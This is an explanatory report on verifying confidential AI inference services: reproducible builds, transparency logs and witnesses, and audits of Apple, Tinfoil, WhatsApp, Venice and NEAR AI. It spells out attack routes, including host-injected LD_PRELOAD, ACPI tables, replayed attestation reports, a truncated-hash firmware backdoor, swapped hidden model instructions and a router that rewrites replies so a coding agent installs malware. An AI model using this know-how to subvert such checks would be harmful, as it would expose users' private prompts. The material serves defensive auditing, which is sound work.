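A build report records a finished event, so customers can reuse it for as long as the hardware maker approves the firmware that was running during the build. If the maker withdraws approval because of a security flaw, the old report fails verification and the company has to run the build again. Unless the build is reproducible, the new program will have a different measurement, so the company will also have to replace the software on its servers.

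### Companies that keep their serving code closed

In *Confidential Inference Systems*, Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the program handling prompts and weights shouldn't need to be secret. In their design, the program is a general-purpose loader that receives the encrypted weights and a key from outside. It must not contain any secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them. The model's owner and the cloud company may share the source only with each other or publish it, but users can inspect what happens to their prompts only if it is published.

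Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the build undermines the assurance if one party controls it. If the model's owner compiles the program, the cloud company and the users can't be sure that the owner hasn't added a way to read their data. The paper gives three ways to solve this:

- All parties repeat a fully reproducible build, including the steps that package the container and the enclave.
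- An analyst compares the binary with the source, using a tool such as BinDiff.
- An outside organisation or open-source project supplies the binary and evidence that it matches the source.

BinDiff compares one binary with another, so the analyst would have to compile the source anyway and then explain each difference. The outside supplier would also need a reproducible build or an analysis of the binary to produce its evidence. A reproducible build is therefore the strongest of the three options. The paper doesn't list building inside a TEE as an option.

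The paper also recommends minimizing outside code, for instance by starting from an empty container image, and vetting the tools in the build environment. It cites a 2016 security talk about SGX build tools that programmers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, which gave attackers on the network a chance to insert malicious code.

These are design principles, not a description of the servers that run Claude. *OpenPcc* similarly criticizes the paper for having no implementation that others could deploy. The general-purpose loader may also be hard to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to work with any model and to receive the model's architecture later as a secret, but serving engines commonly contain code written for particular architectures. If such code arrives encrypted after launch, someone who has reviewed the loader still hasn't seen the code that processes prompts. An attestable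 audit could test that code without disclosing it.

Google discloses less about the software behind Private AI Compute, its protected service for AI requests. *OpenPcc* describes the service's assurances as difficult to verify because Google publishes neither the source code nor a binary that outsiders could inspect. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an undated forum post, Google has released a summary of an outside audit. Readers of such a summary have to trust that Google still runs the software the auditors saw.

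### What OpenAI has disclosed

In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing for business customers whose prompts and replies it promises not to keep. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems can detect some misuse only by examining several interactions together. Either the customer stores the earlier interactions, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the system flags something, OpenAI's staff see only the alert's category and severity.

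The encryption protects the content in storage, but the safety software has to read it to analyse it. OpenAI's promise therefore depends on what this software does with the text. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention attestation, published measurements or any other way for customers to check the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details weren't public yet, and OpenAI promised a white paper for September. The company began introducing the system that month, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*.

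OpenAI has a reason to keep such software secret, because an attacker who knew its rules could avoid setting off an alert. Customers need evidence that only the category and severity reach OpenAI's staff, and an attestable audit with taint analysis could test this without revealing how the system recognises misuse. The test would have to allow for one exception, because OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, even for these customers.

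OpenAI began testing a second product, Private Inference, with a few business customers on 25 November 2026. It uses confidential computing, which means processing data inside TEEs. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the hardware "attested confidential environments" and that customers' data stays protected while the model processes it. In theory, OpenAI's engineers can't read the data. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported the next day that OpenAI had not disclosed how it had implemented the system, who was testing it or when it would be generally available.

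Attestation would improve on a promise about staff access. But if only OpenAI supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the server runs the software OpenAI meant to deploy. To support the fourth premise, OpenAI would have to publish source code that outsiders can rebuild or let an independent builder issue reports on its private source code.

OpenAI's engineers are aware of some of these problems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argues that attestation and similar methods can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also discusses how hard it is to set trust boundaries and update software.

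### Binding an evaluation to the system tested

A matching root hash can show that a live service loads the weights an evaluator tested. To cover the rest of the system, the evaluator can test an attested server and sign a statement containing the server's full measurement, the hash of the test set and the scores. A user's client then compares that measurement with the live service's. The user has to trust that the evaluator ran the test and recorded the scores honestly.

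Running the test inside a TEE reduces this trust, because the hardware signs a statement that a known test program produced the scores. Hugenroth and colleagues note that an attestable build could sign benchmark scores the way it signs a binary. *Attestable Audits* went further and included a working prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1. Its design also allows for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other.

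Imamura sketches, but has not built, a version for a secret model behind an open-source server. The auditing program receives the weights instead of source code, runs a benchmark, such as one for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, and signs the score and a hash of the weights. The live server's software, which outsiders can review, hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the server's attestation report. The user compares the two hashes.

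A score bound only to the weights could mislead users, because the same weights can behave differently under another configuration. A score bound to the complete measurement avoids this problem but expires quickly. For example, the GPU driver update that Cohere's engineers prepared would change the measurement but not the model. An evaluator could repeat a short automated test after every such change, but not months of human testing. A reasonable compromise is to bind lengthy evaluations to the weights and the configuration that affects replies, and to repeat a smaller set of tests for each new measurement.

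Another difficulty is that the test settings in Imamura's design are public, so a developer could train its model on the test questions. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret would have to send them to the auditing program in encrypted form, but the design doesn't let the evaluator supply secret input. *Attestable Audits* is a better fit when the questions must stay secret.

None of these examples links a published safety score to the live measurement of a commercial service. The parts needed to do this exist separately, since services such as Tinfoil already include the hash of the weights in their measurements.

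### The methods compared with a reproducible build

The table assumes that the server's measurement already matches the reference value and compares the evidence for where that value came from.

| Method | What a successful check proves | Whom outsiders have to trust | Can the source stay secret? | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build that independent parties have repeated | The published source and the stated tools produce this binary | At least one rebuilder, and the makers of the compiler | No | A compromised compiler that all the rebuilders share |
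| Build provenance | The build service claims that this binary came from this commit | The build service, its cloud company and anyone who can use the signing key | Yes, but outsiders then see only an identifier | Control of the build service or theft of its key |
| Attestable build | A known builder produced this binary from this commit | The hardware maker, the host's physical security and the authors of the builder | Yes, but outsiders then see only its hash | A stolen hardware key, an escape from the sandbox or an unpinned download |
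| Attestable build with an attestable audit | The binary came from source that received this verdict in this test | Everyone that an attestable build relies on, and the authors of the auditing program | Yes | A stolen hardware key, an irrelevant test or repeated runs until one succeeds |

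## Public logs of released builds

An operator could show auditors one build of its software and serve a chosen user another. Suppose the auditors' build deletes every prompt and its measurement begins 4c1f, while a second build stores prompts and its measurement begins 9ad0. The operator gives the auditors 4c1f as the reference value and gives a journalist's client 9ad0. Both servers run on genuine hardware, both attestation reports pass the signature check, and each measurement matches the reference value that party received. Rebuilding doesn't help if each party receives the source code for only its own version. These checks assume that everyone sees the same reference value, and neither party can tell that this is false.

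A transparency log narrows this gap. If the journalist's client accepts only measurements that appear in a public, append-only log, the operator has to publish 9ad0 before the client will send anything. The auditors can then find a logged build that the operator never gave them and ask what it does. Several web browsers similarly reject website certificates that aren't publicly logged, so an authority that issues a false certificate for a bank has to leave a public record of it for those browsers to accept it.

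### Inclusion and consistency proofs

These logs usually use a Merkle tree, as for model weights, but its blocks are log entries in order of arrival. An entry for a software release might contain the release's name, version and measurement. The log's operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the tree's current root hash and usually the number of entries. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a working example for the software on Pixel phones. The page gives public addresses for the checkpoint and the entries, and the key for checking the signature.

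An inclusion proof is the list of hashes needed to recompute the log's root hash from one entry. For a log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20), it contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash, so a phone can check an entry without downloading the rest of the log.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose a client saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. With h12 as the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and so on, the two roots are:

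R6 = H(h1234 ‖ h56)
R8 = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))

The log's server sends h1234, h56 and h78. The client combines h1234 and h56 and checks that the result equals the R6 it saved. It then uses the same two hashes with h78 to calculate R8 and compares that with the new checkpoint. If the log's operator had changed or removed one of the first six entries, h1234 or h56 would be different, and one of the two comparisons would fail.

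Google's *Transparent Logging* calls a log read-transparent if anyone outside can read it and request both kinds of proof. It adds that full public access isn't always suitable, for instance when a log includes software that is not yet public. An AI company with the same concern could log only hashes and still support the third premise without publishing its source code, which the fourth premise would require.

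### Why logs need witnesses

The two proofs don't protect a client from a log operator who keeps two logs. Suppose both logs have the same first 1,000 entries, but entry 1,001 in the journalist's log is the build that stores prompts, while entry 1,001 in everyone else's is an ordinary release. The journalist's client finds the build in its log, and every later checkpoint it receives is consistent with the earlier ones. The auditors' checks succeed too. Only somebody who compares checkpoints from the two logs would find the split.

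Witnesses make this comparison routine. OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes them as parties who independently verify consistency and prevent split views. A witness stores the last checkpoint it approved, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and adds its signature to the new checkpoint if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed a checkpoint containing one version of entry 1,001 can't approve a checkpoint containing the other, because no valid proof connects them.

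The number of signatures that clients require affects how many witnesses must be dishonest for the log's operator to show conflicting histories to different clients. With five honest witnesses and a requirement of two signatures, the operator could show one history to two witnesses and a conflicting history to two others. If clients require three signatures, two conflicting checkpoints must share at least one witness, so the split works only if that witness is dishonest. If they require four, at least three of the five have to be dishonest.

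Clients can also compare checkpoints directly with one another, a practice called gossip. Rules for log operators are a weaker protection. Apple forbids operators of the certificate logs its devices trust from presenting conflicting trees to different parties, but it can enforce this rule only if somebody discovers a violation.

### One release at Tinfoil

Tinfoil records its releases in the public log of Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore checks the identity of the signer, which may be an automated build job, and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, so publishers don't have to guard a permanent signing key. The signer then signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in its log, Rekor.

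Suppose Tinfoil wants to move a model to a newer version of vLLM. According to Tinfoil, the release then goes through these steps:

1. An engineer puts the new container image's hash in the model's public configuration file and commits the change on GitHub.
2. The engineer marks the commit with a release tag. The tag starts a job on GitHub Actions.
3. The job builds the image and calculates the measurements that a server running it should report.
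4. The job signs these measurements with a Sigstore certificate issued to that job, and the signed bundle goes into the log. The entry also identifies the repository, the commit and the build tools, according to Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025).
5. Tinfoil starts a server with the new release.
6. A verifier fetches the server's attestation report and the signed bundle. It checks the report against the hardware maker's root certificate and the bundle against Sigstore's, then compares the measurements.

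If they differ, the server receives no prompts. Tinfoil's router makes this check on the model's server and confirms that Rekor includes the release. The user's client checks the router before it sends any data. Tinfoil's caching servers supply the reports and bundles faster. They can withhold these files but can't forge them, because the client checks every signature itself.

The router publishes a list of its models so that outside auditors can follow the results of its checks. The list gives each model's repository, release tag, expected measurement and current servers, as well as any servers that failed the check. Each reply identifies the server that produced it. The list is useful evidence only after the auditor has verified the router.

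Tinfoil openly lists the parties that its users still have to trust:

| Party | What it could do if dishonest or compromised | How outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, Intel and Nvidia | Certify a key that signs false reports | They probably couldn't |
| GitHub | Build something other than the tagged source | By rebuilding the image |
| Sigstore | Certify an impostor as Tinfoil's build job, or show users different logs | By watching for unexpected entries and comparing checkpoints |
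| The Go compiler and its dependencies | Add code to the programs that Tinfoil compiles | By using an unrelated compiler, or examining the binary |
| The author of the client's verification program | Approve any server | By reading and compiling the program themselves |

When Tinfoil last updated this list, in September 2025, reproducible builds were still a goal. Tinfoil now describes its image as reproducible, so outsiders can check GitHub's builds by rebuilding each release. The last row is awkward because Tinfoil writes the verification program. The company suggests that large customers compile and distribute their own copy.

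### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and computers to process themselves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* commits the company to publishing the software image of every production build, and to publishing the measurements of all code on these servers in an append-only log. The images include the operating system, the applications, the bootloader and the security processor's firmware. Apple publishes the bootloader and this firmware unencrypted.

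The user's device enforces the rule by encrypting each request with a key and encrypting that key only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. A server running an unlogged build therefore can't decrypt the request. Each server can run only code that Apple has signed and the attestation covers. It can't generate new code while running, which rules out the unmeasured code that torch.compile produces in ordinary serving engines.

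Apple also makes it hard to route a chosen user's requests to a particular server. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, a single-use credential authorises the request without identifying the user, and the device encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. Without these measures, an operator could openly log a bad build and send only one person's requests to servers running it.

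Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that researchers can use to list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. The tools require a Mac with an Apple processor and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can send the virtual machine requests, which it answers with demonstration models, and can modify or debug the software. Apple pays up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

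However, an image's hash may be in the public log for some time before researchers can examine the image itself. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Researchers also can't repeat the builds. Apple has released the source of certain components, such as the program that filters the servers' logs, under a limited licence, but *OpenPcc* notes that much of the remaining code and the build process are private, so researchers mostly have to look for faults in machine code.

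*OpenPcc* also objects that Apple both runs the service and certifies its hardware, so users have no independent party to rely on. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) partly addresses this by announcing an extension in which some requests will run on Google Cloud, on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines in this fleet and promises to publish all binaries. The protections were to arrive gradually during a summer preview, so part of what the announcement describes was still planned. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for the extension.

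### Google's own service

Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* links to instructions for a published ledger and to Google's page on logs for Android. For the first release, though, Google emphasises an outside auditor's approval of the design, and the brief describes further transparency and attestation as future work. A transparency log does exist, since the auditor, NCC Group (2025), reviewed its protocol and the matching of binaries against it.

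eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that many experts welcome Google's willingness to publish cryptographic digests. Digests can show that every user gets the same build, which is the third premise. They don't let anyone examine the build.

### Combining a log with a rebuild

The client can also do the reviewer's work itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to LLM API routers, services that forward requests to several AI companies through one address. An ordinary router can read everything it forwards and rewrite the replies. For instance, it could replace a package name in an installation command so that a coding agent installs malicious software. The paper's system, AEGIS, puts only the code that handles requests and replies in an AWS Nitro Enclave and leaves accounts and billing outside.

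For each release, the router's operator builds the enclave image and signs a manifest containing the source, the build recipe and the resulting measurement. The operator then records the manifest in a public log. Before trusting the release, the client does the following:

1. It checks the operator's signature and reviews the source, which may mean that the user's coding agent reads it.
2. It checks the log's inclusion proof for the manifest.
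3. It checks a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saw to the current one.
4. It rebuilds the source and compares the measurement with the manifest's.

If all four succeed, the client saves the measurement and sends prompts only to an enclave that reports it. Xie and colleagues tested the log checks against a live public log. The client accepted a genuine manifest and stopped when the manifest was missing from the log or differed from its logged entry. It also stopped when the log's history no longer agreed with the saved checkpoint (a fork) or when the log had been rolled back to an earlier state.

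These checks support the third and fourth premises together, but the paper's claim that an operator can't show different clients different measurements is too strong. A first-time client has no saved checkpoint, and even a returning client can detect only changes in its own view. As the paper acknowledges in its limitations, catching a log that shows different clients different views depends on witnesses and gossip. The guarantee also ends at the router, because the paper assumes that the AI company behind the router is honest.

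### Who reads the entries

A log records a bad release but doesn't prevent it. An operator could log a build that stores prompts, serve it to one customer for an hour and then return to the clean build. Every automatic check would succeed. The log would keep the evidence, but the customer's prompts would already be on the operator's disk. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but it does stop an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it. That deters companies with a reputation to lose, but is less of a deterrent to an intruder who has taken over the release process and expects to be gone by the time anyone looks.

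A release with a known security flaw stays in the log permanently, so a client that accepts any logged release would also accept that one. Clients therefore need a rule about which releases are current, such as a minimum version.

Somebody therefore has to examine each new log entry. The publisher can watch for releases it didn't make, which would reveal a stolen account. Outsiders have to find the source for each entry, rebuild it and read what changed. In Tinfoil's router, a reviewer might start with the code that reports usage for billing, because it deliberately sends information out of the enclave. Tinfoil says these records include token counts, the model, the time and the customer's API key, but no prompts or replies. Each new release of the router could change what the records contain.

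Frequent releases make it hard to keep reviewing every logged build. If a careful review takes two weeks and the operator releases twice a week, about four newer builds will be out before the reviewers finish. Reviewers can save time by reading only the changes, but an update to the base image may alter thousands of files. Clients could refuse a release until it has been public for a week, which would give reviewers time to start but would also delay security patches by a week.

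AEGIS reduces the work of review by keeping the reviewed code small. The relay that handles prompts is 851 lines long, and changes to billing or account management don't affect its measurement. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open alternative. Xie and colleagues also planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Xie and colleagues treat this result only as calibration, and ten planted faults are too few to show that agents would catch a fault disguised by a skilled attacker. An inference service would find it hard to shrink its reviewed code this far, because the serving engine has to process the prompt, and engines such as vLLM and SGLang are much larger than a relay.

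## How inference services are audited, and what audits have missed

Public logs and matching rebuilds are of little use until somebody examines the software behind them. The fifth premise is that competent reviewers have found that the source does what the operator claims, and audits provide the evidence for it. Some operators pay a security firm to review their systems with access to private code and production machines. Other services depend on volunteers and small companies, who work from published code and the attestation reports that any client can request.

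### The procedure

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the outsider's basic method. The auditor collects the attestation evidence and looks for any place where the host could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without the attestation showing it. A thorough audit of this kind has eight steps:

1. Fetch the attestation report from the live service. The auditor sends a new nonce and saves the report, its certificates and the event log, so that others can check later what ran that day. A large service uses many machines, so the auditor repeats the request at different times and connects the way an ordinary customer would.
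2. Verify the report. This covers the chain of signatures, the patch level, the debug setting, the nonce and the connection's key.
3. List every measured component. The auditor replays the event log and reads the deployment file whose hash the report contains, which gives a list of hashes for the firmware, the kernel, the system disk, each container image and the weights.
4. Trace each component to a source commit or, failing that, to a binary that a known publisher released.
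5. Rebuild whatever outsiders can rebuild and compare the hashes. Closed GPU libraries and variable compiler output will leave gaps, so the auditor writes down whom users have to trust for each remaining component.
6. Look for unmeasured inputs. The auditor lists everything the host passes to the virtual machine, changes each item in turn, and checks that either the measurement changes or the measured software refuses to start.
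7. Review the code and the configuration. The auditor follows a prompt from the point where the service decrypts it and notes every way its text could leave the TEE, including logs, error messages and usage statistics. Administrative functions need the same attention, because a stranger who can reach them may be able to change what the service does.
8. Repeat the work for each release, including the configuration, because a new setting can make old code unsafe.

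For an imaginary service, the auditor's notes might look like this:

| Component | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and system disk | Rebuilt them from source | Match |
| GPU driver | Compared its hash with Nvidia's package | Match, but users have to trust Nvidia |
| Proxy that decrypts prompts | Rebuilt it and read all of the code | Match, no faults found |
| Serving engine | Checked the signed provenance, because the rebuild differed | Users have to trust the build service |
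| Model weights | Packaged the public files and recomputed the root hash | Match |
| Logging level | Found that the host supplies it at startup | Unmeasured |
| Engine's administrative functions | Read the deployment file | No password set |

Most of the table is reassuring, but either the logging level or the missing password could break the operator's promise. An audit summary that reported only the number of matching hashes would omit this.

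In step 6 the auditor has to act like an attacker, because running a service normally shows only that its checks pass when nothing is wrong. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the report of an audit by Trail of Bits, describes starting Meta's virtual machines with altered disks, startup files and virtualization software. In one test the auditors changed a file so that it no longer matched its entry in the public log. The checking program detected the mismatch and stopped with an error, but the main service started anyway, because the tool that built the image had ignored the setting meant to make the service depend on the check. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, recommends more tests of this kind and suggests that they would have caught many of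 the faults the audit found.

Outsiders can run such tests only if they have a copy of the software and a way to start it. Apple gives researchers both of these for Private Cloud Compute. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta write open-source tools for starting its images on machines rented from AWS, Google or Microsoft, so that anyone could compare the resulting measurements with the log.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

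WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. Its Private Processing system lets users send messages to a language model, for instance to summarize a long conversation, while keeping the text inside protected virtual machines on AMD processors with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system's privacy and security.

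Before launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to do an audit. In February 2025, six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it: two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code, the internal documents and access to deployed machines, and they assumed that an attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. In April and May they spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

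Much of the result was favourable. The consultants found no sign that Meta could see users' messages during processing or keep them afterwards. The app refused to connect to a virtual machine that showed evidence of tampering, and Meta had to enter approved code in a public log. They also reported 28 issues:

| What Meta did | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
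| Fixed the issue | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Fixed part of it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left it open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

The blog post's opening is more optimistic than this table. It says that several vulnerabilities compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched them all, but Meta had only partly fixed two of the eight high-severity issues when the audit report appeared.

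The eight high-severity issues can be sorted by the premise that each one threatened:

| Premise | High-severity issues |
|---|---|
| 1. Genuine, uncompromised hardware | The app believed the patch level that the firmware reported. It accepted any AMD chip, including one outside Meta's data centres. The virtual machines didn't check the GPUs' attestation reports. |
| Tacit: the report comes from the machine that answers | An attacker could reuse an old report. |
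| 2. The measurement covers everything relevant | The host could add environment variables. It could also add hardware tables. |
| 3. Everyone sees the same reference value | The app accepted entries from logs that Meta used for testing, which nobody monitored. |
| 4. The reference value comes from the source | Outsiders couldn't rebuild the images. |
| 5. Reviewers have approved the source | None |

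The empty last row partly reflects how the consultants divided their time, since half of it went to infrastructure.

### What Meta changed

At startup, each virtual machine copied files from a disk that the host attached, including certificates, proofs from the log and a file of environment variables for one of its services. A host that added LD_PRELOAD to the variables file could have run its own code with full administrator rights without changing the attestation report. Meta now permits only a fixed set of variables. Each value can be at most 50 characters long and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, which rules out a full file path.

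The unmeasured hardware tables were the ACPI tables that make the BadAML attack possible. The consultants confirmed the weakness by adding a harmless table that wrote a recognisable number into the virtual machine's memory. Meta then replaced the bootloader with one that compares the table it receives with a hash of the expected table, which is now included in the launch measurement. The consultants asked Meta to publish the table too, because outsiders can't judge a table from its hash.

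WhatsApp's app read the patch level in the attestation report but never compared it with the level in AMD's certificate for the key that signed the report. An attacker who had taken over firmware at level 3 could have written "level 8" into the report, and the app would have accepted that number. The certificate would still have given level 3, because AMD's firmware derives its signing key from the patch level and the attacker couldn't obtain the level 8 key. Meta added the comparison.

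The attestation reports also lacked a nonce. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could copy its private connection key and its report, then pose as that machine from an ordinary server for as long as the app accepted the report. Because the app accepted any AMD chip, the attacker could have bought one and taken their time breaking into it outside Meta's buildings. The app now sends a random value when it opens a connection, and the report has to contain that value. This fix may be incomplete, since the TU Dresden researchers who attacked seven ways of binding reports to connections listed Private Processing among the affected systems.

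Meta only partly fixed the problem that its system would accept any AMD chip. It now records each server's identity when it first joins the system, and publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Outsiders can check whether the log includes a chip whose keys have leaked, but they can't confirm that the listed chips are in Meta's data centres. Meta says a future design will let clients verify the host cryptographically.

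### The images that outsiders couldn't rebuild

The other partly fixed issue, TOB-WAPI-18, concerns reproducible builds. The virtual machines ran a customised version of CentOS Linux that combined public packages with programs Meta had compiled itself. An engineer had compiled the OVMF firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. Neither outsiders nor Meta's own security engineers could reliably trace the firmware to a version of the source.

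Hess and colleagues describe a hypothetical insider who replaces the firmware with a copy that compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's hash instead of all 32. Finding a malicious kernel that matches all 32 bytes is infeasible, but matching 4 takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which a single computer can make quickly. The altered firmware would pass every ordinary test, and its measurement would go into the public log during a routine update. Reviewers who examined the binary would have to notice one changed comparison.

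The consultants judged the system by a standard they call eventual transparency, under which malicious code may run for a while if someone is likely to discover it. They concluded that a single engineer could have added code that nobody would ever find, which would have made the public log much less valuable.

Meta has since automated its builds, with provenance checks, and now builds every binary from version-controlled source or compares it with a version-controlled list of hashes. These changes would make the firmware attack harder for an insider. They help Meta's own staff more than outsiders, who still can't rebuild the whole image and so depend on Meta for the fourth premise. Lilly's experiment with a reproducible kernel is a step towards changing this. Until Meta completes that work, independent researchers can examine the binaries Meta publishes, but they can't do the continuous verification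 Meta promised without trusting its build system.

The consultants also recommended that Meta publish each image within a fixed time after logging it. If Meta has to keep a security fix confidential for longer, an outside reviewer under contract could examine the change and publish the result.

### What Meta left open

Meta gave a reason for each of the eight issues that it did not fix:

| Issue | Severity | Meta's reason |
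|---|---|---|
| An insider might pick out users by region | Informational | This gets harder as more people use the service, and Meta plans to change how the app fetches its access tokens |
| The app's own logs might include sensitive data | Low | Code review and limits on data collection reduce the risk |
| Other usage data might help to identify a user | Informational | Meta has seen no evidence that the current logs allow it |
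| Future quantum computers could decrypt recorded traffic | Informational | Meta is working on new encryption, and users' anonymity makes such an attack unlikely |
| An observer can see the length of an encrypted reply | Low | The attack would be sophisticated and reveal little |
| The hash of private files ignores their names | Low | Private files can't contain code that runs in the virtual machine |
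| The host might infer text from memory access during tokenization | Informational | Meta will follow the research and continue to harden its systems |
| The log's records aren't linked to one another | Informational | Two companies would have to collude |

Most of these reasons are acceptable for a service at launch, but the file names show how a measurement can cover a file's contents without covering its use. Meta keeps the model's weights and hidden instructions private and logs only a hash of each folder. That hash covers the contents of the files in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names themselves. Suppose that a folder contains two files:

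- "long", with the instruction X
- "short", with the instruction Y

The logged hash is H(H(X) ‖ H(Y)). If an insider renames the first file "ignored" and the second "long", the order and the hash stay the same, but the service now applies Y to long conversations. Meta's reason deals with files that contain malicious code, but a swapped instruction contains no code and would still change how the model behaves. The harm is limited because reviewers under confidentiality agreements can see both instructions. Packing the folder into a single archive before hashing would solve the problem. Modelwrap does something similar when it puts a model's files into one disk image.

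The unlinked log records weaken the third premise. Cloudflare signs a series of numbered records, but no record includes a hash of the one before it. Somebody who starts monitoring late therefore has to compare every record with an earlier observer's copy to confirm that both saw the same history. If each record included the hash of its predecessor, comparing the newest one would be enough. A false history would require Cloudflare's cooperation, as Meta says, but consistency proofs and independent witnesses would remove the need to rely on Cloudflare.

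### The limits of a paid audit

The Trail of Bits team didn't comprehensively analyse the software that ran the model, left out AMD's and Nvidia's firmware and drivers, and didn't attempt physical attacks. They found that the model files were in a format that can contain executable code. Meta fixed this by switching to the vLLM engine, which doesn't load models from that format. The switch came after the main review, and the later checks of all the fixes took five days in total. The audit gives good evidence about how WhatsApp attests its machines but much less about the engine that processes the messages.

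Meta also commissioned NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), which assessed the same message summary service. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group reported 21 issues, bringing the total to 49. Hiring two firms reduces the chance of missing a fault, but neither audit covers Meta's later releases.

Meta has considered dividing its images so that researchers wouldn't have to analyse the base image again each time an application changed. One team would own the base image, and others would publish their applications in separate containers with their own measurements. The consultants warned that a malicious application that escaped from its container could make the virtual machine report false measurements for the containers, and that the public log might never have recorded the malicious package. They recommended that the base image load only packages with a valid proof from the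 log.

### Reviews of the independent providers

Smaller companies that sell inference inside TEEs have had much less professional scrutiny than WhatsApp. Miller knows of only one professional audit of their shared software, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. NEAR AI and Phala build on dstack, and Venice, which resells access to models, relies on it for its encrypted mode. An audit of dstack doesn't cover the serving engines these companies run on top of it or their own programs. None of the providers Miller knows of offers rewards for reporting faults in this software, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute.

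Most of the other reviews come from volunteers and small companies. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of every NEAR AI image since July 2026, dozens in all. This is the closest any outsider has come to the eighth step of the procedure, but covering so many images means each review has to be less thorough. If teemoon spent the 12 engineer-weeks that Trail of Bits spent on WhatsApp on each of just 24 images, the work would take 288 engineer-weeks, or more than five years for one person.

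Venice advertises end-to-end encryption, which should prevent Venice itself from reading customers' conversations. In November 2026 a researcher called KTibow reported a weakness in it. The protected machine encrypts its answer to a key that arrives with the request. That key travels outside the encrypted part of the message and passes through Venice's server, so an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could substitute another key and read the answer.

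The argument's second premise failed because the key that determines who can read the reply came from outside the TEE, and nothing authenticated it. Measuring the key wouldn't help, because every customer has a different one. The customer's app would have to put the key inside the encrypted part of the request or sign it in a way the TEE can check.

Four volunteer reviews since March had examined the same code and missed this gap. They included one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who built a program that encrypts requests to Venice. The reviewers may have missed it because each component worked correctly on its own. The protected machine encrypted its answer to the key it received, and Venice's server forwarded messages as designed, so a reviewer who examined either one alone could have approved it. KTibow's work usually involves following requests from one company to another, which may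 have made the gap easier to see.

### NEAR AI

NEAR AI runs SGLang inside its protected machines and publishes its deployment files. SGLang has administrative functions, including one for updating a model's weights, that operators are supposed to protect with a password. NEAR AI's files did not set one. Its proxy, which receives requests and passes them to SGLang, was supposed to keep outsiders away from these functions.

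Between 6 and 8 November 2026 an attacker found a fault in the proxy, reached an administrative function through it and ran malicious code on an inference server, according to Miller. NEAR AI's incident report, as The Block summarises it, explains that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The breach also exposed other data:

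- account details of about 100 users, taken through an internal system behind a discontinued chat feature
- the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older deployment that did not run in the confidential environment
- two cloud customers' access keys, which appeared in logs

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored private chats or uploaded files. It ended the attacker's access, patched all its inference servers and replaced the affected credentials.

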